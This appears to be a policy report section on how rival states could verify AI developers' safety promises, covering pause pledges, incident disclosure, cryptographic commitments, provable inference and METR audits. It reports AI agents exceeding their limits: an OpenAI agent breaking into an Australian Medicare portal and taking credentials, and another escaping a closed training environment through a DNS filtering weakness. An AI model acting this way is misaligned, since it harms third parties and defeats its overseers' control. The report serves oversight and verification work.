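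The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to judging conduct. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Some indicators cover conduct, including how companies responded to major incidents and how they govern military use. Others reward a company for endorsing a statement on superintelligence or answering the institute's survey, which doesn't show whether it kept its word. The experts chose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so a reader can't tell how much any broken promises lowered a company's grade.

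The experts ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, though only with a C+. About two weeks after they stopped collecting evidence, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's commitment to pause, which it dropped in February 2026, is one of the openly revised promises. The company published the new text, gave its reasons and kept its existing safeguards.

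The old promise had also been weaker than it looked. GovAI points to a footnote that allowed Anthropic to depart from its own standards. In 2023 this required an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a catastrophe. The second version was much broader, and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company could always have revised the policy, but that it had been easy to get the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast". GovAI adds that Anthropic failed to correct this impression. A foreign analyst who relied on the headline promise would therefore have misjudged it even before February.

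One reason Anthropic gave for the change was that its old policy discouraged it from announcing that a model had crossed a threshold, since an announcement could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. A strict promise can therefore make a company less honest in reporting test results. The new policy requires less of Anthropic but makes it report regularly on the risks it is taking and its reasons for going ahead. A rival that mainly wants information might prefer the new policy, while one that wants restraint has clearly lost something. GovAI's writers had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they concluded that being honest about this was better than retaining a promise it wouldn't honor.

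The index's reviewers said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". Four competitors retreated from similar promises, so the honesty of any one company is probably not the main explanation. A rival should expect a promise to pause even if competitors do not to be least reliable in a close race, which is when the rival would most want it kept.

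### OpenAI's two pauses

In August 2026, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI did so because its agents had broken into Hugging Face and because early evidence suggested that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold after the two weeks ended. This looks like a declared process working roughly as described, since a warning from testing led to stronger safeguards during development.

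The second pause followed an escape on 20 September. The most detailed of the news reports is *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), from the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. An agent working on a research task in a closed environment tried and failed to reach a search engine directly. It then found a weakness in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used it to contact a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, abandoned the training run involved and told the public on 25 September. It resumed on 1 October.

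Eleven days without training is a real but small setback in a race. The pause is good evidence that OpenAI wants to control its models but, like the company's spending on monitoring, weak evidence of how anyone intends to use them. Outsiders also had to take OpenAI's word that training had stopped. The Beijing newspaper did so without any sign of doubt, and treated the pause as a warning about the dangers of capable agents. Chinese intelligence may have been more sceptical.

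OpenAI described its repairs in *Securing our frontier model training environment* (2026), published in October. It had used its strongest models to attack the new defences, and they found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. In November the company published new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now has no live internet access, a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and a model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release. These promises are much easier to contradict than a general commitment to safety. If a research agent turned up on the live internet during frontier training next year, either OpenAI would have broken the rule or its containment would have failed, and the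 company's own logs might show which.

### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026, while training an experimental model to do research, OpenAI asked it how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model was for internal use only and lacked some of the safeguards on OpenAI's public products. OpenAI wanted it to answer from published statistics, but it had trouble finding them.

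After failing to get non-public data from a government health institute, the model turned to a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found it could run commands on the server through the public page without a password. Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) sets out OpenAI's later account that the model ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model saw anyone's medical records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

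The dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which used almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister tabled in parliament in November. The entry for 22 September comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian.

| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
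|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the website | 0 |
| 12 August | By now OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after a review of old training runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator know | 92 |
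| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach at the United Nations in New York on 23 September. Earlier that month, Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach.

OpenAI also got an important point wrong in its email. It told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but the public statement at the end of September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Nothing suggests that OpenAI lied, but it made this error after waiting four weeks to get its facts straight.

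Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more before contacting anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) quotes him saying OpenAI had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information". He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

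OpenAI sincerely meant its model to use public statistics but could not make it do so. By contrast, it chose to wait four weeks after recording the breach before telling Australia. OpenAI doesn't appear to have promised Australia prompt notice, however, so even the delay wasn't clearly a broken promise. Its safety framework dealt mainly with testing models and adding safeguards, and a foreign government that read it would have had little idea whether it would be told if those safeguards failed.

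### The same breach between rivals

Even Australia, a close American ally, waited nearly three months to learn of the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find it and another 29 to report it, and the Australian government took nine more to inform its leaders. These three delays need different remedies. The incident channel that the United States and China discussed in September would mostly shorten the last one, because American officials can't warn another government about something a company hasn't noticed or hasn't told them.

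Suppose the website had belonged to a Chinese ministry, and Chinese engineers had found the agent's files in late June. They would have seen commands and stolen credentials, but no mention of skin medicines. If Beijing had complained, American officials could have truthfully replied that they knew nothing about it. OpenAI's admission in September would have made that denial look like a lie and given Beijing good reason to doubt later denials.

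A more careful reply would be that Washington had ordered no such operation and would make American developers search their records. But the government would need the power to compel them, and the search is slow. By October OpenAI was using about 7,000 dedicated chips, costing more than $500,000 a day, to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. Governments setting up an incident channel should probably agree in advance that a first answer may be incomplete and that a later correction is not proof of bad faith.

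OpenAI's conduct can also be read more favourably. It reported a breach that its victim would probably have missed, and by October it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents misbehaved. According to 北京商报, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three escapes, two of which the affected companies had not noticed until Anthropic told them. A developer acting in bad faith would have kept quiet about all of this. *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reported the apology and Albanese's praise for the company's openness since the disclosure without hinting at espionage, though Xinhua might have written differently about a breach of a Chinese portal.

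The same openness makes a company's record look worse. OpenAI has a long list of known incidents because it went looking for them, and a developer that never reviewed its old training runs would look cleaner. If rivals only count disclosed incidents, they will penalize the developers that are easiest to monitor. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI cyber incidents, which both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome. A legal duty would make silence riskier, and disclosure would do less to set a developer apart. It would also limit how long a developer could take to decide, which took OpenAI 29 days.

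### What little is known about Chinese developers

There is little evidence on whether Chinese developers did what they declared. None of the three Chinese companies that signed in Seoul (MiniMax, 01.ai and Zhipu, now called Z.ai) had published a framework by late 2025, and Z.ai still hadn't by the summer of 2026. This broke their promise, which five signatories from elsewhere had also broken. The White House study covered no Chinese companies, and no comparable study appears to have checked whether the seventeen Chinese companies that signed their industry's safety commitments in December 2024 kept them.

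The 2026 index graded three Chinese developers, giving Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- each and DeepSeek a fail. None had published a safety framework, and only Z.ai answered the institute's survey, so these grades partly measure how little the companies disclose. The reviewers found that Z.ai had some useful arrangements for responding to incidents and that Alibaba was more open than its Chinese peers about how prone its models are to misbehave. They also criticised all three for relying on government regulation instead of developing their own safety strategies. If Chinese regulators do supervise them closely, most of the evidence would be in official files that foreigners can't see.

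There is also no Chinese counterpart to the documents tabled in Canberra. An American analyst who hasn't heard of any Chinese AI agent escaping can't tell whether none did, whether nobody looked, or whether somebody looked and reported only to Beijing. The lack of reports should therefore barely change the analyst's opinion in either direction.

### When breaking a promise would be worth more

Developers give up little by keeping most of the promises that researchers have scored. As before, a company that has an even chance of getting caught and would then lose 20 will keep any promise if it would gain less than 10 by breaking it. A researcher who checked thirty promises, each offering a gain of 1 if broken, would find perfect compliance and could not distinguish this company from one that would keep its word however much it could gain by breaking it. Breaking a promise not to exploit a decisive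 lead in AI might bring a gain of 1,000. The closest promise on record is the pledge to pause, which four leading developers weakened or withdrew. OpenAI's stops of two weeks and eleven days show that a developer will make a moderate sacrifice, but not that it would let a competitor overtake it.

A record is more useful for predicting routine behaviour, such as how quickly a company reports an accident. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the June breach and five days to announce the escape in September. The second incident was milder and came to light when Australian anger was at its height, so the two cases don't establish a habit. But a foreign government could track this delay, and steadily shorter delays would be a reason to take the company's next notification more seriously.

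Wartime conduct depends much less on the developer. According to the index, journalists asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children during the campaign against Iran. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human had made the final decision. If he is right, Anthropic kept to its declared limits, but a government that had studied its compliance record would still have had no warning of how the American military would use the model.

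## Tests of what outsiders can check

OpenAI could tell Australia about the Medicare breach only because it had kept records of old training runs. Developers and armed forces create such records whenever they test, approve, buy or use a model. An outsider with access to these records can compare them with what the developer or government declared.

### Seven kinds of record

| Record | Declaration it could confirm | Who holds it | How it could mislead |
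|---|---|---|---|
| Dated test reports | "We tested this model for hacking skills before release" | The developer; sometimes an outside tester | Staff backdate a report or leave out tests that went badly |
| Release approvals | "Two senior officials approve every release" | The developer or defence ministry | Officials sign without reading, or grant waivers that sit in another file |
| Model specification histories | "We have not loosened the model's rules" | The developer; anyone who saved the public versions | A separate private version applies to government customers |
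| Training and usage logs | "The model had no internet access during training" | The developer; sometimes the company that rents it chips | Somebody deletes entries, or the logs cover only some systems |
| Incident reports | "We report serious accidents within 72 hours" | The developer, its regulator and perhaps the victim | Nobody noticed the accident, or staff classed it as minor |
| Contracts | "No armed force buys this model from us" | The seller and the buyer | The sale goes through a reseller, or the contract is classified |
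| Staff testimony | "Our engineers followed the published procedure" | Current and former employees | The employer coaches or frightens witnesses, and each knows only part of the story |

A developer with the only copy of a test report could easily rewrite it, but a contract is harder to change because the customer has a copy too. Two records from different holders can therefore be more useful to an inspector than an archive from one. For example, if a report describes two weeks of attempts to make a model write malware, but the company that rents out the chips billed the developer for almost nothing in those weeks, the inspector would have good reason to doubt the report.

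This kind of cross-checking is hardest for military systems, because a defence ministry may hold every record in the table, own the chips and be able to prosecute any employee who talks.

Even honest records can be incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company relied on an AI agent to review roughly 141,000 test runs. The review found the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July but missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. In August, staff assembling material for METR came across these transcripts, which contained a fourth case. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had its own model, Claude, review the 9.2 million flagged. This review found all four known cases again and no others as serious.

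Finding all four cases is a modest test of the search. A search that missed half of all such cases would have found all four only 6% of the time, and one that missed a fifth would have done so 41% of the time. So the search is unlikely to be very poor, but it could still be mediocre. The four cases also arose in tests built by the same outside partner, and the search may be worse at finding other kinds. A rival would also object that the company used its own model to check its own logs.

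### How a cryptographic commitment works

An inspector who arrives a year after a test can't easily tell whether somebody has since rewritten the report. Cryptography offers a cheap solution to that particular problem:

1. The developer puts the report in a file and adds a long random number.
2. It runs the file through a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash.
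3. It publishes the hash somewhere that fixes the date, such as a newspaper, or hands it to the rival's embassy. It keeps the file secret.
4. A year later it gives the inspector the file, including the random number.
5. The inspector runs the file through the same formula. If the result matches the published hash, the file is the one that existed on the day of publication.

Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash using a good modern hash function, so the developer can't swap in a better report later. The random number stops outsiders from guessing the contents. Without it, if the file contained only the word "passed" or "failed", a rival could hash both words and see which one matched.

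Even if the hash matches, the inspector doesn't know whether the report is true. An engineer could have invented the test results before the company published the hash. The company could also have run ten tests and hashed the results of only the nine that went well.

The developer could publish hashes of several versions of the same report and later reveal whichever version suited it. To prevent this, the two sides would have to agree in advance on how many hashes the developer may publish and what each one covers, for example one for each release.

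A developer can combine the hashes of many records into a single published hash, using a structure called a Merkle tree. It can then reveal one record out of a million, along with about 20 other hashes that let an inspector confirm the record belonged to the original set, while keeping the other records secret. If 5% of the records are false, an inspector who picks 60 at random has about a 95% chance of picking at least one false record. The inspector would still have to recognise it as false, and could not pick a record that the developer had left out of the set.

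Comparing the records with something physical can expose omissions. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the developer's logs account for only 5.9 million, the inspector can ask what happened to the other 1.3 million. Some chips may have been idle or under repair, or they may have been training a model that the developer didn't mention.

Commitments could also make accidents easier to explain. Shoker and colleagues recommend disclosing weaknesses beforehand for this purpose, but that would tell an enemy how an army's drones fail. The army could instead give a neighbour the hash of a report on a fault and reveal the report only if a drone strayed across the border. The neighbour would then know that the army hadn't invented the fault after the incursion. This would work only if the army had committed to a few specific faults, because if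 it had committed to hundreds, it could find one to fit almost any incursion.

### Proving which model gave an answer

An honest test report is of limited use if the developer tests one model and deploys another. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a working prototype for detecting such a switch. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that users today can't check that their answers come from the model the developer named. A routing service might substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker might tamper with the text before it reaches them.

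In FlashProve, the provider first commits to a particular model. When the model answers a question, the provider also produces a mathematical proof that the answer came from that model and that question. The proof is a zkSNARK, a type that is short, quick to check and can keep the model's weights secret. A user could therefore confirm that the provider hadn't switched models, without learning how to copy the one it used.

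FlashProve is a prototype, described as "intermediate progress" in Constantin (2026), *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times. (MoE, or "mixture of experts", models use only part of their network for each piece of text.) At that overhead a provider could hardly prove every answer, but proving one in a thousand would add only about 7% to 10% to its costs. The provider would first have to commit to all its answers and then let somebody else choose which ones it must prove. Otherwise it could use the declared model only for answers it expected to have to prove.

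Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify agreements to slow AI development. They could support the declaration "the model in service is the one we tested", which no published safety framework can do by itself. But someone has to receive the model's answers and request the proofs. A customer in Shanghai could do this with a commercial chatbot, but a Chinese officer couldn't do it with the copy on the Pentagon's classified network. Each proof also covers only the answer it comes with, so it can't rule out other models running elsewhere.

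### Six layers of verification

Proposals for verifying agreements between states cover much more than individual answers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) sets out six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI development and use. One is inside the AI chips, two use equipment outside them, and three depend on people.

A chip with suitable security features could sign a certificate describing the work it had done. The signature would be hard to forge without tampering with the chip, but the country that designed the chip might know how to tamper with it. Chinese and American officials would therefore have reason to distrust certificates from each other's chips.

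Equipment outside the chips would avoid some of that problem, since both countries could inspect it or build it together. Network taps could record the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure physical signs of activity such as power use. Inspectors could then choose a small part of the recorded work, run it again on a computer they trusted and compare the results. This would take much less computing than repeating a whole training run. However, the same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines, because they may do the arithmetic in a different order, which changes the rounding. Engineers would need to remove those differences or agree on how large a difference could arise without cheating.

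Whistleblower programmes are one of the layers that depend on people. An engineer may know about a hidden project even if it uses chips that no inspector has seen.

The argument for using several layers is that a cheating state would have to evade all of them. If each of the six had an independent 30% chance of detecting a violation, at least one would detect it 88% of the time. But a secret data centre might evade all three technical layers at once. On the same assumptions, at least one of the three layers that depend on people would then detect it 66% of the time, and less often if the state had picked only its most loyal engineers.

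Baker and colleagues think states could eventually check compliance this way, but engineers have not yet built or stress-tested most of the technology. Hashes are ready now and FlashProve exists as a prototype, but a full system that two hostile states would both trust is still at the research stage.

### A test, a missing model and a promise

To verify the claim "we tested this model", an inspector needs evidence of one event. The developer can provide the report and the logs, and let the inspector interview the engineers who ran the test. If the inspector still has doubts, the developer can rerun the test on the same model while the inspector watches. Providing this evidence would be easier for an honest developer, who would mostly have to find the right files, than for a forger, who would have to make all of it consistent.

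The claim "We have no undisclosed model" is much harder to check, because inspectors would need to search everywhere a model might be. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has a secret model, and that a state with one would keep it away from declared sites 80% of the time. If inspectors search every declared site thoroughly and find nothing, the rival's estimate falls only to 26%. If spies found enough secret sites for inspectors to search that a state could keep a model out of their reach only 20% of the time, the same result would lower the estimate to 8%.

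Inspectors who monitored the chips might notice a large secret training run. They would have little chance of noticing that somebody had copied a finished model, which fits on storage that a person can carry, and cheaply adapted it for military use.

Developers sometimes volunteer that they have an unreleased model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, covers one that the company calls Model 2. But a foreign analyst can't tell from the report whether Anthropic had other unreleased models that it didn't disclose.

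No record can confirm "we will never use it for attack", because the promise concerns decisions that nobody has made yet. Finding an attack plan wouldn't disprove it either, because armies prepare plans they never intend to use. The attack itself might be the first evidence that the promise was false. Patell and Guest suggest replacing such promises, where possible, with "foreclosure guarantees", which are steps that make the attack difficult or impossible. Inspectors could then check whether those steps had been taken. But the options that Patell and Guest think might work best are very speculative, partly because they depend on technology that doesn't exist.

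Even a claim about testing can be too vague to verify. "We ran this test on 3 March and the model solved 12 of 40 problems" is either true or false, but "We tested the model and the risk is low" also requires a judgement about what the results mean. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, writes that companies mostly make the vaguer kind of claim. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence than audit claims that nobody can cleanly prove or disprove.

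This is a serious objection to building an international inspection system around today's safety frameworks. Two governments could agree on which tests a developer had run and still disagree about whether its model was safe. The objection is weaker for narrower declarations, such as who approved a release or whether a model had internet access.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's claims several times, with varying access. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a 2025 trial in which Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on the risk of sabotage by its models, answered written questions and let METR interview staff. In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly concluded that another Anthropic report didn't adequately support its own conclusion about automated research. METR then updated its review and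 expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report along similar lines.

The review of October 2026 concerned misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic had argued in its August Risk Report that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from this was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, based their assessment only on the internal version of that report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training.

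METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. So METR accepted the conclusion about July's models, but not that the same process would give a reliable warning about next year's. A foreign reader who saw only that METR "agreed the risk was low" would miss these reservations.

The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is direct evidence that a redacted safety report can leave readers too optimistic, even if the developer removed the material for good reasons. But because Anthropic had also written the internal report, the reviewers could judge whether its argument held together but not whether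 it had left out an important incident.

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and changed no conclusions. However, if a company can veto reviews, outsiders may never learn about the least flattering ones, so a veto right lowers the value even of reviews published without redactions.

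METR had much deeper access for its next audit, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models, mostly to analyse the data.

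METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. So even with eleven weeks of access, the auditors couldn't determine whether research had sped up a little or a lot.

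METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could at least disclose that there were redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which followed a trial audit of four developers, states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it.

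One example shows how much difference the private material can make. In its public August report, Anthropic described a large speed-up in its research from AI, but less than a doubling of the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

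The public statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have imagined a figure of 1.3. The difference matters because doubling the pace of progress is one way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

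Preparing for an audit can also improve a developer's own knowledge. Anthropic found its fourth break-in only because staff were assembling transcripts for METR's audit.

### Would Beijing believe METR?

Some American critics don't think METR is independent enough even for a domestic audit. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, comparing them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has, whereas bank supervisors' authority comes from the law.

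Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. This is a fair criticism, though few people understand these systems well enough to audit them, and many of those people know one another.

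METR's record is better than those ties might suggest. It publicly criticised Anthropic in May, October and November, although Anthropic could have ended METR's access. An auditor that only wanted to please Anthropic probably wouldn't have written any of the three reviews, so Chinese analysts could take them as evidence that METR tells the truth about the company.

A rival state would have much less reason to think that METR could tell it about the American government. METR examined misalignment and the speed of research, and neither would show how the Pentagon plans to use Anthropic's models. METR is also an American organisation, and Washington could prevent it from reporting on the relevant work by classifying that work or refusing access to it.

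Redaction makes an auditor's conclusions harder for outsiders to check. Cotra argues that auditors should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can check their judgement and have to trust only that they aren't lying. Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the November assessment, so outsiders had to trust METR's judgement as well. The redactions were meant to avoid helping competitors. That reason applies especially strongly to Chinese readers, so the audience that most needs reassurance is likely to see the least evidence.

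Beijing would probably believe METR's alarming findings more readily than its reassuring ones. An American auditor has little obvious reason to report falsely that an American company has doubled its pace, and people tend to give bad news more weight. A truthful audit could therefore make a rival more worried.

### Domestic, joint and neutral auditors

| Auditor | Why a rival might believe it | Why it might not | Danger to secrets |
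|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic auditor | It can get close access, and it may criticise its host in public | The host's government can restrict it, and the developer may control its access | Lowest, since the auditor answers to the host's courts |
| Joint inspection | The rival's own experts see the evidence | The host chooses what to show them | Highest, since those experts report to their own government |
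| Neutral body | Neither side controls it | It needs scarce experts, and each side may suspect that the other has recruited some of them | In between, depending on who employs the inspectors |

Domestic auditors are the only outsiders with much practice at checking. From 2028 Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers, which should make it harder for a company to withdraw access after a bad review. The requirement addresses one of Gyges's objections but does little to reassure Beijing, because an Illinois auditor would still be American and would have no authority over the Pentagon.

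Joint inspection suffers most from the tension between openness and security, because an engineer from a rival state can't forget how a model works after seeing it. Shoker and colleagues propose a limited version, in which states test models together without examining their internal workings. Visiting experts would question a model and try to make it misbehave, learning about its behaviour without necessarily learning how its developer built it. States could run these sessions privately, as they do diplomatic war games, and later exchange test questions and descriptions of training data if trust grew.

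Such a session gives only a partial view, as Shoker and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody has time to ask a large model everything. The visitors' questions would also reveal their worries, and the host could bring a more restrained model than the one it uses. If the host committed to the model beforehand and supplied a proof like FlashProve's for each answer, the visitors could at least confirm that they had tested the declared model. The overhead would be tolerable for a session of a few hundred questions.

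A neutral body would put neither rival in charge, but it would need staff who understood the technical evidence, and most of them would come from the United States, China or their partners. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a foreign government's testers can report unwelcome findings. According to Anthropic, the institute disclosed an incident of its own while testing Claude Mythos 5. But Britain is an American ally, so China would hardly regard its institute as neutral. An institute from a country close to neither side might be more acceptable but know much less.

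States could divide the work so that nobody has to see everything. A domestic auditor would examine the full records, and the developer would publish a hash of them. The neutral body would then choose at random which records the auditor must open in front of it, so the auditor couldn't show only the flattering ones. A joint team would test the finished model. The developer's most valuable methods would stay with the domestic auditor.

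This arrangement could make it quite hard to lie about whether a particular model had passed a particular test. It would expose a secret model only if the records, the chips or an employee revealed it. The United States and China could try it first on an old commercial model whose secrets are no longer worth much, to see whether the procedure works before risking anything they want to protect.
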